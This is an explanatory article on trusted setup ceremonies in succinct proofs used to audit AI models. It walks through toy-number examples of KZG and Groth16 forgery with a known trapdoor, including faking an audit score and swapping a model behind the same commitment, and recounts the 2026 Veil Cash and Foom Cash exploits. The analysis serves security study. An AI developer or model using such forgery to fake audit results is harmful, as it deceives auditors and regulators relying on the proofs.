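# Trusted setup ceremonies and their assumptions in succinct proofs about AI models

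## What a succinct proof about an AI model claims and where a setup comes in

A succinct proof, or SNARK ("succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge"), is a short piece of data with which one party convinces another that it carried out a computation correctly. Checking the proof takes far less work than the computation did, and the proof can keep some of the inputs secret. Blockchains brought such proofs into wide use, for example in anonymous payments, and researchers have since adapted them to AI models. Many of the shortest proofs require public parameters, called a structured reference string (SRS), that are computed from a secret number. This number is called the trapdoor, or "toxic waste", because anyone who knows it can make convincing proofs of false statements. In a trusted setup ceremony, many participants compute the string together, each adding a secret of their own, so that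 nobody learns the trapdoor unless every participant colludes or is compromised.

These proofs are useful in AI auditing because developers and auditors both have information to protect. Developers of the strongest models keep their weights private. Weights are the billions of numbers that training produces and that determine what a model does. Auditors want to keep their test questions from developers, who could train on them. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) explains that testing through the developer's own interface exposes the questions in plain text, and it reports no known case of an outside evaluator receiving unencrypted frontier weights to protect a benchmark. With a succinct proof, the developer can run the tests itself and prove the result without handing over the weights.

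### The claim and its parts

Suppose a developer, A (the prover), wants to show an auditor, B (the verifier), that its model passed at least 990 of 1,000 test cases. A first publishes a commitment to the weights, a short value that fixes them without revealing them. The simplest kind is a hash, the output of a function that scrambles data of any length into a short value that nobody can control. B then chooses the test cases, sends them to A, and publishes a commitment to them so that outsiders can later check the proof without seeing the tests. A runs the model on the test cases and makes a proof that the committed model passed at least 990 of the committed cases.

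A has to commit before B chooses. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) requires the same order in its audits of language models, because a trainer who saw the tests first could tune the weights to them. A eventually sees the tests, so B cannot treat them as unseen when testing A's next model. *Double Blind Evals* avoids this by sending the weights and questions, both encrypted, into a sealed region of a processor, which requires trusting the hardware.

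The proof concerns a circuit, the computation written as additions and multiplications over a finite field. A finite field is a finite set of numbers that can be added, subtracted, multiplied and divided. The whole numbers from 0 to 16 form one if arithmetic wraps round at 17, as hours do on a clock, so 9 + 12 = 4. Since 5 × 7 = 35 = 1, dividing by 5 means multiplying by 7. Real systems use primes of dozens of digits. To fit a neural network into such a field, engineers scale up its fractional weights and round them to whole numbers, and they handle other operations by looking up values in a fixed table.

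The circuit must also check that the model passed at least 990 of the 1,000 test cases. For each case it computes a value b that should be 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and it enforces b × (b − 1) = 0, which only 0 and 1 satisfy. It then adds these values to get a total S. "At least" has no direct meaning in arithmetic that wraps round, so the circuit instead requires S − 990 to appear in the table 0, 1, 2, …, 10.

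Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, write the general form of such a claim as C(x, w) = y. C is the circuit, x the public input, y the public output, and w the witness, the private data that only the prover has to supply. In the example, x holds the two commitments and the number 990, w holds the weights, the test cases and every intermediate value of the 1,000 runs, and y is "yes".

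Cryptographers want a proof system to have several properties. Completeness means that an honest prover, A, can always convince the verifier, B, of a true claim. Soundness means that A cannot, in practice, get B to accept a false claim, whether by swapping in other weights, altering the circuit or inflating the score. Zero knowledge means that B learns nothing from the proof beyond the truth of the claim. This protects the weights but not everything about the model. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that proves facts about training as well as use, and notes that it reveals the model's architecture.

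The "knowledge" in the SNARK's full name matters because B needs to know that A has weights that pass B's tests, not only that such weights exist. A 32-byte commitment is far shorter than billions of weights, so countless sets of weights share any one commitment, and some of them would almost certainly pass. A proof only that passing weights exist behind the commitment would therefore be worthless. ZKProof (2022), a standards initiative, makes the same point about hash functions, noting that if every possible output has some input, a proof is informative only if it shows that the prover knows one. Formally, an efficient procedure must be able to extract the witness from any prover who succeeds. Soundness also holds only against provers with limited computing power, because A could find the other weights if it had unlimited computing power.

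Even a flawless proof covers only what A and B committed and what the circuit computed, so it cannot make up for poor tests or show which model A's customers are using. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) accepts that a proof cannot make up for poor tests. To check which model is in use, it proposes that customers can challenge the developer to prove that a particular output came from weights with the same hash as those in the original proof.

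A does nearly all the work. For a small language model with 250,000 parameters, South and colleagues needed 2,781 seconds to prove one run and 2.69 seconds to check the proof. A's proving key, the data it needs to make proofs, took up 219 gigabytes, while B's verification key took up 4.2 kilobytes. A language model runs once for each token (a word or word fragment) it generates, so proving 1,000 one-token answers from that model in sequence would take a single machine about 32 days. When Waiwitlikhit and colleagues proved a training step of an image classifier at increasing numerical precision, proving time grew from 47.5 to 328.3 seconds, while verification time stayed at about 10 milliseconds.

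Provers have become much faster. Liang and colleagues report a proving time of 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model, counting only the operations their benchmark covers, and verification takes under half a second. But *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it examined offered such proofs, and judged the overhead for frontier models to be orders of magnitude too high.

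### Computing with hidden numbers

B can check so quickly because A sends numbers in a hidden form that still permits some arithmetic. The hiding place is usually an elliptic curve, a set of points (x, y) that satisfy an equation such as y² = x³ + 3, with coordinates in a finite field and a rule for adding two points to get a third. Let the coordinates wrap round at 101. The point (1, 2) lies on the curve, since 2² = 4 = 1 + 3. To add a point to itself, the online notes *Pairing Programming* give this recipe, which for the present curve reads:

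- λ = 3x² / 2y
- new x = λ² − 2x
- new y = (x − new x) × λ − y

For (1, 2), λ is 3/4, which is 26 in this field because 4 × 26 = 104 = 3. The new x is 26² − 2 = 674 = 68, and the new y is 74. Doubling three more times gives (65, 98), (18, 49) and (1, 99). The last point is sixteen times the first, and it is the mirror image of (1, 2) because 99 is the same as −2. Adding (1, 2) once more gives the neutral element, the curve's version of zero, so the multiples of (1, 2) form a group of 17 elements.

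The notation [x] stands for the sum of x copies of the point (1, 2). So [1] = (1, 2), [2] = (68, 74), [4] = (65, 98) and [8] = (18, 49), and the numbers inside the brackets wrap around at 17. Anyone can add two points without knowing their numbers. For example, adding the points [4] and [8] gives [12]. Finding x from [x] is the discrete logarithm problem. In this toy group, a few seconds of trial and error shows that (18, 49) is [8]. In the groups used in practice, the number of elements is about 77 digits long, and no known method lets an ordinary computer solve the problem in a realistic time.

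Being able to add hidden numbers does not let anyone multiply two of them. For that, cryptographers use a pairing, a function e that takes a hidden number from one group and a hidden number from a second group and returns their product, hidden in a third. In the notation of *On the Size of Pairing-based Non-interactive Arguments* (Groth, 2016), which marks each group with a subscript, e([a]₁, [b]₂) = [ab]ₜ. Suppose A sends B the hidden values [4]₁, [5]₂ and [3]₁ and says that the third is the product of the other two. B checks whether e([4]₁, [5]₂) equals e([3]₁, [1]₂). The left side hides 20, which is 3 after wrapping round at 17, and the right side also hides 3, so the check succeeds. It would have failed if A had sent [6]₁ as the product. In a group of realistic size, B would have learned none of the three numbers.

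No pairing takes elements of the third group as input, so B can multiply two hidden values but cannot multiply the result by a third. This is enough for Groth's proof system, now known as Groth16. A proof consists of three group elements, and B checks a single equation with three pairings, however large the circuit.

### Where the parameters come from

B cannot save this much work without help prepared in advance. B has to know which circuit the proof is about, but reading a circuit for 1,000 runs of a large model would take about as long as running the model that many times. Somebody must therefore reduce the circuit to a short key beforehand. B also cannot check A's multiplications one by one, so proof systems encode them all in polynomials and test these at a single point.

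Testing one point is enough because two different polynomials of low degree agree at very few points. Over the 17-element field, x² + 1 and 5x − 5 agree only at x = 2 and x = 3. If A substitutes one for the other and B tests a random point, A gets caught 15 times out of 17, and in a field of realistic size practically always. If A knows in advance that B will test at 2, the substitution always goes undetected. So the test point must be one that A could not plan for. Groth16 includes it, in bracketed form, in the public parameters. STARKs, a family of proof systems without a trapdoor, derive it by hashing what A has already committed to.

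B could also pick the point in a live exchange with A, but that exchange may not convince anyone who was not there. A proof that a regulator or customer can check later needs parameters that everyone shares.

Whether shared parameters are safe depends on how somebody made them. *SoK*, a survey of trusted setups by Wang, Cohney and Bonneau, starts from a case that needs only two points. A Pedersen commitment to a number w is the point w × G + r × H, where G and H are public and r is a random number that keeps w hidden. Let G be [1] and H be (18, 49). A commits to a weight of 5 with r = 3 and publishes the sum, (12, 69). Suppose A knows that H = 8 × G. The commitment is then 29 × G, because 5 + 3 × 8 = 29, but 13 + 2 × 8 is also 29. A can later claim that the weight was 13, with r = 2, and B cannot disprove it. Anyone who can open the commitment both ways can also work out the 8, since it is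 the only solution to 5 + 3t = 13 + 2t. The commitment therefore binds A exactly as long as A cannot find the number t for which H = t × G.

There are two ways to produce H. Someone can pick 8 and publish [8], and must then be trusted to forget the 8. Or everyone can agree on a public phrase and hash it to a point on the curve. That point also corresponds to a number, but nobody has ever known it, and finding it would require solving the discrete logarithm problem. Wang and colleagues call the first kind of setup private-coin and the second public-coin, or transparent.

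Hashing does not work for systems that need a series of points whose hidden numbers stand in a fixed relation, such as [τ], [τ²], [τ³] and so on for one secret τ. KZG, a widely used scheme for committing to polynomials, is one such system. A hash function yields unrelated points, so in practice someone has to compute the series from secrets, and the result is an SRS. Wang and colleagues consider transparent setups clearly better for security. They say trusted setups are still used because transparent systems have longer proofs, slower checking or both.

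The choice depends little on what A wants to prove. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues can build their audit proofs on KZG, which requires an SRS, or on another commitment scheme that doesn't.

In Groth's definitions, the setup algorithm outputs a reference string and a trapdoor. A second algorithm, the simulator, uses the trapdoor to produce valid-looking proofs from the public statement alone. Cryptographers use the simulator to establish zero knowledge, because if someone without the weights can produce the same proofs, the proofs cannot be leaking the weights. But if A had the trapdoor, A could use the same simulator to certify 990 passes for a model that failed every test.

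Whoever makes an SRS can prove to B that it has the right form, but not that they erased the trapdoor, because a copy of ordinary digital data may always survive somewhere. B could generate the SRS alone, but a regulator would then have to trust B. If A generated it alone, any proof A made with it would be no more convincing than A's word. So B has to decide what to believe about how the SRS was made before relying on a proof that uses it.

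## The KZG string of powers and what its secret allows

KZG lets a prover commit to a polynomial with a single point on an elliptic curve and later prove the polynomial's value at any input. *Constant-Size Commitments to Polynomials and Their Applications* (Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg, 2010) introduced it for tasks such as splitting a secret among several people and issuing credentials whose holder can reveal only some attributes. Designers of succinct proofs adopted it later. According to *On Knowledge-Soundness of Plonk in ROM from Falsifiable Assumptions* (Lipmaa, Parisella and Siim, 2024), almost all known zero-knowledge SNARKs whose proofs stay the same length for any amount of private data use KZG, explicitly or implicitly.

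In the audit example, A could commit to the weights with a plain hash, but could open the commitment only by revealing every weight. A Merkle tree hashes the weights in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on until one value remains. This lets A reveal a single weight with a short chain of hashes, about 18 for a model with 250,000 weights. With KZG, A sends one point instead, whatever the size of the model. On BLS12-381, a widely used curve, that point takes 48 bytes, according to the online textbook chapter *Polynomial Commitment Schemes*.

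### Committing to weights and proving one of them

Whoever runs the setup picks a random secret τ, publishes the string [1], [τ], [τ²], …, [τᵗ] in the first group and [1] and [τ] in the second, and then discards τ, which no later step needs.

Let τ = 7 and t = 4, in a group of 101 elements, so hidden numbers wrap around at 101 instead of 17 as on the toy curve above. The string is [1], [7], [49], [40], [78], because 7 × 49 = 343 ≡ 40 and 7 × 40 = 280 ≡ 78 (mod 101). In a group of realistic size, A and B could not read the hidden numbers from the points, but they could use pairings to check that the points hide successive powers of one number. For instance, they could check that e([49]₁, [1]₂) equals e([7]₁, [7]₂).

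Suppose A's model has only five weights: 5, 8, 11, 14 and 17. A needs the polynomial that takes these values at X = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Fitting five values usually requires a polynomial of degree 4, but these lie on a straight line, f(X) = 3X + 2, which keeps the arithmetic short.

The commitment is the hidden value of f at τ. A does not know τ but can compute the commitment from the string by addition alone: 3 × [7]₁ + 2 × [1]₁ = [23]₁. A publishes C = [23]₁.

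B now asks for the fifth weight. A answers 17 and has to prove that f(5) = 17. If that is true, f(X) − 17 is zero at X = 5, and a polynomial that is zero at 5 is divisible by X − 5 without remainder. A divides:

(3X + 2 − 17) / (X − 5) = (3X − 15) / (X − 5) = 3

The quotient q(X) is the constant 3. A commits to it in the same way as to f, and the resulting point, [3]₁, is the proof. Since f(X) − 17 = q(X) × (X − 5) for every X, the equation also holds at τ, and B can test it there with a pairing:

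- B subtracts the claimed value from the commitment: [23]₁ − [17]₁ = [6]₁.
- B subtracts the position from the published [τ]₂: [7]₂ − [5]₂ = [2]₂.
- B checks that e([6]₁, [1]₂) equals e([3]₁, [2]₂). Both sides hide 6, so B accepts.

To check a proof π that the polynomial committed to in C has value v at position z, the verifier tests whether e(C − [v]₁, [1]₂) = e(π, [τ − z]₂). This takes two pairings regardless of how many weights the model has. The prover can also open many positions with a single curve point, by dividing by the product of the factors X − z for those positions.

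### Forging an opening

Now let A claim that the fifth weight is 40. Dividing 3X + 2 − 40 by X − 5 gives 3 with a remainder of −23, so no quotient polynomial exists and A has nothing to commit to. Someone who knows that τ is 7 does not need one:

- The commitment hides f(7) = 23. Subtracting the false value gives 23 − 40 = −17 = 84.
- The position gives τ − 5 = 2. Dividing by 2 means multiplying by 51, because 2 × 51 = 102 = 1.
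- The forged proof is 84 × 51 = 4,284 = 42, hidden as [42]₁.

B runs the usual check, computing [23]₁ − [40]₁ = [84]₁ and [7]₂ − [5]₂ = [2]₂. The pairings e([84]₁, [1]₂) and e([42]₁, [2]₂) both hide 84, since 42 × 2 = 84, so B accepts 40 as the fifth weight.

The forger did not need to know the 23. Multiplying the point C − [40]₁ by 51 gives the same proof, so anyone with τ can open someone else's commitment at any position to any value.

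B cannot detect the forgery by examining the proof. Exactly one point passes the check for each claimed value, and an honest prover with suitable weights would have sent that same point. For example, the polynomial g(X) = 42X + 32 also takes the value 23 at X = 7, since 294 + 32 = 326 = 23, so its commitment is [23]₁ as well. Its value at 5 is 40, and dividing g(X) − 40 by X − 5 gives 42. The commitment that A published for the weights 5, 8, 11, 14 and 17 is therefore also a commitment to 74, 15, 57, 99 and 40. In this small field, about 104 million sets of five weights share it. As *Polynomial Commitment Schemes* points out, a KZG commitment fixes only the value f(τ). B relies on A being unable to find a second polynomial with that value.

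If A, the developer, holds τ, it can let B audit one model and later serve customers another whose weights open the same commitment. As long as the weights leave at least one power in the string unused, A can choose every weight of the replacement model freely and set the coefficient of the unused power so that the polynomial has the same value at τ as the audited model's. The customer challenges that South and colleagues propose would give no protection if the commitment were a KZG commitment, since both models would match it.

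A does not need a second model to fake the test score. In a SNARK built on KZG, A commits to polynomials that hold the weights and the intermediate values of the computation, then opens them at a random point z that A could not predict. Each of the 1,000 test results must satisfy the rule b × (b − 1) = 0. The polynomial b(X) holds the result of case i at X = i, and Z(X) = (X − 1)(X − 2)…(X − 1000) is zero at exactly those points. The rule holds in all 1,000 cases exactly when Z(X) divides b(X) × (b(X) − 1). So A commits to the quotient T(X), and B checks that b(z) × (b(z) − 1) = T(z) × Z(z). *PlonK* (Gabizon, Williamson and Ciobotaru, 2025) describes the current form of PLONK, a proof system that combines all the rules of a circuit into one test of this kind.

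Suppose the model fails every test, and A enters 990 as the result of the first case and 0 for the others. The total is 990, as required, but 990 × 989 is not 0, so no quotient T exists. Knowing τ, A can commit to any polynomial in place of T, wait for z, compute the value T(z) would need, and forge an opening to it. A real circuit has further rules that tie each b to the model's answers, and A can get past them in the same way.

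### What KZG assumes when nobody knows τ

Because of the remainder of −23, A could forge the opening without τ only by producing the point [3 − 23/(τ − 5)] as the proof. A knows 3 and −23 but cannot compute the point [1/(τ − 5)]. Under the strong Diffie-Hellman assumption, nobody who sees only the string can produce a number c and the point [1/(τ + c)], even if they choose c themselves. The forgery above would require doing this for c = −5.

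Kate and colleagues base the binding property of KZG on this assumption, and the toy numbers show why it is enough. If A opened the fifth position to 17 with proof [3] and also to 40 with proof [42], anyone could subtract the proofs and divide by the difference of the values: (3 − 42) / (40 − 17) = −39/23 = 51, which equals 1/2, or 1/(τ − 5). So anyone who could open a commitment two ways could also break strong Diffie-Hellman.

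Strong Diffie-Hellman is a stronger assumption than that nobody can compute τ from the string. An attacker trying to break it can choose c, so a vast number of different answers are valid, and a longer string gives the attacker more to work with. Kate and colleagues listed an efficient scheme with weaker assumptions as an open problem. Assuming that nobody can compute τ is enough if A has to produce two complete polynomials with the same commitment, not just two conflicting openings. The difference of the two polynomials is zero at τ, and standard algorithms can find a polynomial's zeros. For f and g above, 39X + 30 = 0 has the single solution X = 7.

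A SNARK is a proof of knowledge, so B also has to be sure that A knew a specific polynomial when publishing the commitment. Security proofs usually obtain this from the algebraic group model, which simplifies what attackers can do by assuming that an attacker who outputs a point must also state how to build it by adding up multiples of the points it has received. For KZG those points are the string, so an attacker who outputs [23] has to supply, say, 3 and 2, which are the coefficients of the polynomial. Any pairing check that happens to succeed at τ but would fail for the polynomials as a whole then again yields an equation that has τ as a solution.

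Real attackers need not follow the model. They can hash a phrase to the curve, as in the transparent setup for Pedersen commitments, and get a point without knowing any such coefficients. Lipmaa and colleagues note that cryptographers have built contrived schemes that are secure in models of this type and insecure in every actual group. The gap also affects a common shortcut for shortening proofs, which PLONK uses in a more elaborate form. The shortcut has a security proof in the algebraic group model, but its basic version fails against attackers who can hash to points.

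For the early-2024 version of PLONK, Lipmaa and colleagues gave a security proof that replaces the algebraic group model with two assumptions related to strong Diffie-Hellman. Both are falsifiable, meaning that a referee could set the problem and check an attacker's answer. The security proof still treats the hash function as perfectly random. One of the two assumptions is new and concerns a particular step of PLONK, so there has been less time to build confidence in it. A slightly altered PLONK avoids this assumption, but its proofs are 5,248 bits long instead of 4,992.

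Computers have checked the proofs for KZG itself. *Formalisation of the KZG polynomial commitment schemes in EasyCrypt* (Palak and Haines, 2025) verifies that KZG is correct, binding and hiding. *On the Formal Verification of Polynomial Commitments* (Rothmann, 2026) uses the Isabelle proof assistant and also verifies the argument, in the algebraic group model, that the prover must know a polynomial. These results make a mistake in the mathematics of KZG unlikely, but they don't show whether anyone kept τ. In the games that Rothmann formalises, the setup draws τ at random and the attacker receives only its hidden powers, so the theorem does not cover an attacker who has a copy of τ.

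### The length of the string and the circuits it serves

A string that ends at [τᵗ] can hold t + 1 numbers in one commitment, because a polynomial of degree t has t + 1 coefficients. With the five points in the example, A can commit to five weights. A sixth would usually require [τ⁵], which A cannot compute from the other points. Kate and colleagues note that finding the next power is as hard as finding [1/τ], which cryptographers believe is infeasible. Whoever makes the string therefore sets the highest degree of polynomial that anyone can commit to with it. At 48 bytes a point, a string for 250,000 weights takes 12 megabytes.

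A can get around the limit by splitting a long list over several commitments. PLONK does this with its quotient polynomial T, which A cuts into three pieces. If each piece has n coefficients, B recombines them at the random point z as the first piece plus zⁿ times the second plus z²ⁿ times the third. Lipmaa and colleagues note that without the cut PLONK would need a string three times as long. Each extra commitment lengthens the proof, so A can't split everything into small pieces and still keep the proof short.

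An audit needs a longer string than the weights alone require. PLONK's polynomials have one place for each gate (an addition or multiplication) in the circuit, and the version with the fastest prover needs a string with as many points as there are gates. A circuit that runs a model 1,000 times generally has far more gates than the model has weights. *Lite-PoT* (Ng, Moreno-Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) describes the number of powers as the limit on how complex a provable statement can be.

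Within that limit, one string serves every circuit. PLONK commits to polynomials that describe the circuit. In simplified form, one of these, s(X), is 1 at each multiplication gate and 0 at each addition gate. If a gate has inputs a and b and output c, the rule s × a × b + (1 − s) × (a + b) − c = 0 covers both kinds of gate. Other polynomials record which outputs feed which inputs. Anyone can compute these commitments from the public string, without a secret, and B needs to do so only once per circuit. If B raises the number of test cases from 1,000 to 1,001, the circuit changes, and B computes new commitments from the same string.

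Cryptographers call such a setup universal. Kate and colleagues had already suggested that many systems could share one set of parameters, since anyone can use pairings to check that the parameters have the right form. PLONK's setup is also updatable. A new contributor can mix in a fresh secret at any time, and the string is safe if at least one contributor was honest. Groth16's setup is circuit-specific. It combines the polynomials that describe the circuit with secret numbers, so changing the circuit to cover 1,001 test cases would require a new setup with new secrets.

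Groth16 needs a new setup for each circuit, but its proofs are shorter and its prover does less work. A Groth16 proof has three group elements, while the version of PLONK with the fastest prover needs nine, plus six field elements. Gabizon and colleagues estimate that a PLONK prover does about 1.1 times as many group operations as a Groth16 prover when the circuit has only multiplications, and about three times as many when additions outnumber multiplications five to one. For an auditor whose tests change with every model, avoiding a new setup each time may well be worth the longer proofs and extra prover work.

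SNARKs that share a string also depend on the same secret, τ. Wang and colleagues warn that anyone who knows τ can break the soundness of every SNARK built on the string, including those for circuits written after the setup.

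## Groth16 keys and their circuit-specific phase

Groth16 depends on five secret numbers (τ, α, β, γ and δ), while KZG depends only on τ. The Groth16 setup uses these numbers to make a proving key for the developer and a verification key for the auditor, and both keys work for only one circuit. The setup has two phases, and anyone who learns the secrets of either phase can forge proofs. In February 2026, strangers took all the funds from two blockchain applications whose makers had skipped the second phase.

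### The keys and the three-point proof

Take an audit with only two test cases and the claim that the model passed S of them. S is public. A private value k is 1 if the model passed the first case and 0 if it failed, so the second result is S − k. Leaving out the gates that would tie these results to the model's answers, the circuit has two multiplications:

- k × (k − 1) = 0
- (S − k) × (S − k − 1) = 0

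Groth16 puts the left-hand factors into one polynomial, L(X), and the right-hand factors into another, R(X), with L(1) = k, L(2) = S − k, and R(X) = L(X) − 1. A third polynomial holds the gate outputs, which are all zero in this circuit. So, as in PLONK's test, the developer has to show that t(X) = (X − 1)(X − 2) divides L(X) × R(X), with a quotient h(X). If the model passed the first case and failed the second, S and k are both 1. Then L(X) = 2 − X and R(X) = 1 − X, so their product equals t(X) and h(X) = 1.

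The secrets, with small values in the group of 101 elements, are:

| Secret | Value | Source | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ | 7 | Phase 1 | The hidden point at which the auditor tests the polynomials |
| α, β | 3, 5 | Phase 1 | Force the developer to use the same values in L and R |
| γ | 1 | Fixed in most software | Multiplies the public part of the equation |
| δ | 2 | Phase 2 | Keeps the private part apart from the public part |

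For each value in the circuit, the setup publishes one point that combines the value's share of L, multiplied by β, with its share of R, multiplied by α. The value k enters both polynomials with the factor 3 − 2X, which is −11 at τ, so this gives (5 + 3) × −11 = −88 = 13. Because k is private, the setup divides 13 by δ to get 57 and puts [57]₁ in the proving key. S enters with the factor X − 1, which gives (5 + 3) × 6 = 48. The constant −1 in R gives 3 × −1 = 98. The auditor knows S and the constant, so the setup divides these two numbers by γ instead and puts [48]₁ and [98]₁ in the verification key. The proving key also contains [t(τ)/δ]₁ = [30/2]₁ = [15]₁ for the quotient, and in larger circuits the same number multiplied by τ, τ² and so on.

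The usual names for the three points of a proof are A, B and C. The numbers they hide are:

- a = α + L(τ) = 3 − 5 = 99
- b = β + R(τ) = 5 − 6 = 100
- c = 57 × k + 15 × h = 72

The auditor works out the public part from the verification key, p = 98 + 48 × S = 45. Programs usually call the point [p]₁ vk_x. The auditor then checks one equation:

e([a]₁, [b]₂) = e([α]₁, [β]₂) + e([p]₁, [γ]₂) + e([c]₁, [δ]₂)

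The left side encodes 99 × 100, which equals 2 modulo 101. The right side encodes 15 + 45 + 144 = 204, which also equals 2 modulo 101, so the auditor accepts.

If the auditor checked only that a × b equals c, the developer could send 2, 3 and 6 without running any model. With α and β, the product (α + L) × (β + R) contains the extra terms β × L and α × R, which the developer can balance only with the setup's points for the individual values. Each of those points combines a value's contributions to L and R, so the developer cannot use k = 1 in L and k = 0 in R. Groth added γ and δ to prevent a prover from using a point meant for one term of the equation in another. For zero knowledge, the developer also adds random multiples of δ to a and b and adjusts c to match, so that two proofs of the same claim look unrelated.

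### Why Groth16 remains in use

A Groth16 proof consists of three curve points. On BN254, the curve that most Groth16 systems use, they take 128 bytes, according to *Groth16, Intuitively*, a 2026 tutorial from zkSecurity, a firm that audits zero-knowledge software. On BLS12-381 they take 192 bytes. Proofs in some newer systems take hundreds of kilobytes. Groth proved that no pairing-based proof of this type can consist of a single point, and left open whether two could be enough.

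Checking a proof also takes little computation. A benchmark in Docs.rs' *spawn zk snarks*, the documentation of a Groth16 library, measured 0.76 milliseconds. According to *zero knowledge*, a page in Cardano's developer documentation, one check uses between a fifth and a quarter of the computing budget of a single script on that blockchain. Only the sum p adds to the auditor's work as the number of public inputs grows, since it takes one point multiplication per input, and the audit of 1,000 cases has only three.

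zkSecurity (2026) still counted Groth16 among the most widely used proof systems in July. Many projects now use it as a wrapper: they make a long proof in another system, then use Groth16 to prove that the long proof passes its check. A verifier who sees only the short proof then depends on the Groth16 setup, even if the inner system has no trapdoor.

To make the proof as small as he could, Groth accepted a strong assumption. He proved security in the generic group model, in which attackers can only add points, pair them and compare the results. Kohlweiss, Maller and colleagues, in *Snarky Ceremonies* (2021), needed only the algebraic group model, which they call the weakest idealised model in which anyone had proved Groth16 secure. They also treat a hash function as perfectly random.

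### What each phase produces

Phase 1 publishes the powers of τ and the same powers multiplied by α and by β. For the two-case audit these are [1], [7], [49], [3], [21], [5] and [35], with copies in the second group. Nothing in this list is specific to the audit. As with the KZG string, anyone can use it to evaluate polynomials without knowing the secret. Bottinelli (2020) works through a small example in *Security Considerations of zk-SNARK Parameter Multi-Party Computation*.

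Between the phases, someone uses this to encode the circuit in the points. Since t(X) = X² − 3X + 2, the point [t(τ)] is [49] − 3 × [7] + 2 × [1] = [30]. The number for k is 3 × 3 + 3 × 5 − 2 × 21 − 2 × 35 = −88 = 13, as before. This step involves no secret and produces a complete key with δ = 1.

In phase 2, each participant multiplies δ by a random number and divides all the private points by the same number. If there is only one participant and their number is 2, then δ becomes 2, [13] becomes [57] and [30] becomes [15], which are the values in the proving key above.

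No participant changes γ. Kohlweiss and colleagues omit it from their description, which is equivalent to fixing it at 1, and their security proof covers that version. γ does not need to be random or unknown as long as δ is.

### Forging a proof with the secrets of either phase

Suppose the developer knows that δ is 2 but knows none of the other secrets. It claims the model passed five cases out of two. No k satisfies both gates when S is 5, so no honest proof exists. The auditor computes p = 98 + 5 × 48 = 338 = 35.

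The developer copies [α]₁ and [β]₂ from the verification key and sends them as the first two points of the proof. The left side of the equation now equals the first term on the right, so the other two terms must cancel. This requires p + δ × c = 0, or c = −p/δ, which in the usual notation is C = −vk_x/δ. Since 1/δ = 1/2 = 51 in this group, the developer multiplies the point [35]₁ by −51 and gets [33]₁. The auditor finds 3 × 5 = 15 on the left and 15 + 35 + 66 = 116 = 15 on the right, and so accepts the impossible claim of five passes out of two.

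A developer who knows τ, α and β but not δ can compute the same forged point. The proving key contains [15]₁, which the developer knows to be [t(τ)/δ]₁. The developer computes t(7) = 30 and divides the point by 30, which gives [51]₁, or [1/δ]₁. The developer can also compute p = 35 as a plain number, and multiplying [51]₁ by −35 gives [33]₁. Here the forger knows p as a number and has 1/δ only as a curve point, the reverse of the forgery that used δ.

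In most circuits, knowing τ alone would be enough to forge a proof. Once the forger has [1/δ]₁, the proving key's points for two private values usually give two equations in the unknown points [α/δ]₁ and [β/δ]₁. By solving them, the forger gets everything needed to build −p/δ.

An auditor might notice a proof that begins with exact copies of [α]₁ and [β]₂. The forger can disguise the copies by adding random multiples of δ to them and adjusting c, just as an honest prover does. The forged proof then has exactly the same probability distribution as honest proofs of a true claim, so no statistical test can detect it.

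An honest phase cannot make up for a compromised one, so the theorem of Kohlweiss and colleagues requires at least one honest contribution in each phase. Someone who learns δ can forge proofs for only one circuit, whereas a phase 1 leak affects every circuit that uses the same phase 1 string.

### Two deployed keys without a phase 2

Both applications used Circom, a language for writing circuits, and snarkjs, which generates the keys. zkSecurity's *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected* (February 2026) traces the failure through the snarkjs code. The command that creates a key sets both γ and δ to the generator of the second group, [1]₂, as a placeholder. A separate command adds a phase 2 contribution, which makes δ random. The command that exports the verification key works whether or not anyone has contributed. Honest proofs also pass the check under the placeholder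 key, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal the problem.

When γ and δ both equal 1, the forger does not need a secret. In the example, C = −vk_x gives c = −35 = 66, and the right side is 15 + 35 + 66 = 15 again. zkSecurity tried this on a tutorial circuit that proves knowledge of two factors of a public number. It forged a proof for 999 using only the verification key, and snarkjs accepted the proof.

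Veil Cash ran a privacy pool on the Base network. Users deposited 0.1 ETH (ether, Ethereum's currency) and later withdrew it by proving that they had made one of the deposits, without revealing which. On 20 or 21 February 2026, according to DefiLlama, a site that tracks such projects, someone withdrew 29 times without having made a deposit. They made all 29 withdrawals in a single transaction, each with an invented serial number, and emptied the pool of its 2.9 ETH, then worth about $5,700.

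zkSecurity's post gives the loss as 5 ETH in its summary but 2.9 ETH in its detailed account. The larger figure may include funds that were rescued. Rekt's *Default Settings*, an article on a site where anonymous authors write about cryptocurrency thefts, reports that the security firm Decurity moved 2.025 ETH out of Veil's remaining pools before anyone else could take it. The person who had emptied the first pool later returned the money, and Veil said it had recovered everything.

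Foom Cash, a lottery on Base and Ethereum, had the same fault in its keys. On 26 February a member of zkSecurity's team, known online as duha_real, took 99.97% of the lottery's tokens on Base with ten forged proofs. Decurity took 99.99% of those on Ethereum with thirty. zkSecurity describes both as rescues and says that some websites wrongly reported an attack. Rekt's *The Unfinished Proof* reports that Foom had publicly invited anyone to take the tokens on Base if their code could do it, then demanded 90% back, and finally let duha_real keep about $320,000. Decurity returned $1.84 million the same day and received a fee of $100,000.

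Press accounts put the FoomCash loss at between about $1.4 million and $2.26 million. zkSecurity gives $1.4 million in one place and $1.5 million in another. QuillAudits' *FoomCash $1.6M Exploit* (2026) counts more than $1.3 million on Ethereum and $316,000 on Base. Rekt's $2.26 million equals the sum that Decurity returned plus the two rewards. zkSecurity's token counts for the two networks add up to Rekt's total of about 24.3 trillion, so the writers probably valued the same tokens at different prices.

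zkSecurity calls these the first known exploits of zero-knowledge circuits in live use, but cautions that someone may have exploited earlier flaws without anyone noticing. An outside firm had audited Veil Cash, but Rekt reports that the contract holding the verification key was outside the scope of that work. zkSecurity admits that the same thing could have happened to its own clients, because they often do not show it the deployed system.

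At zkSecurity's request, the security firm Dedaub then searched many Ethereum-compatible blockchains for contracts that store the same second-group point twice. It found a few Groth16 verifiers with the fault, none of which had significant recent activity or funds. Several public code repositories had the same fault, including a teaching copy of the Tornado Cash privacy service that 248 users had bookmarked.

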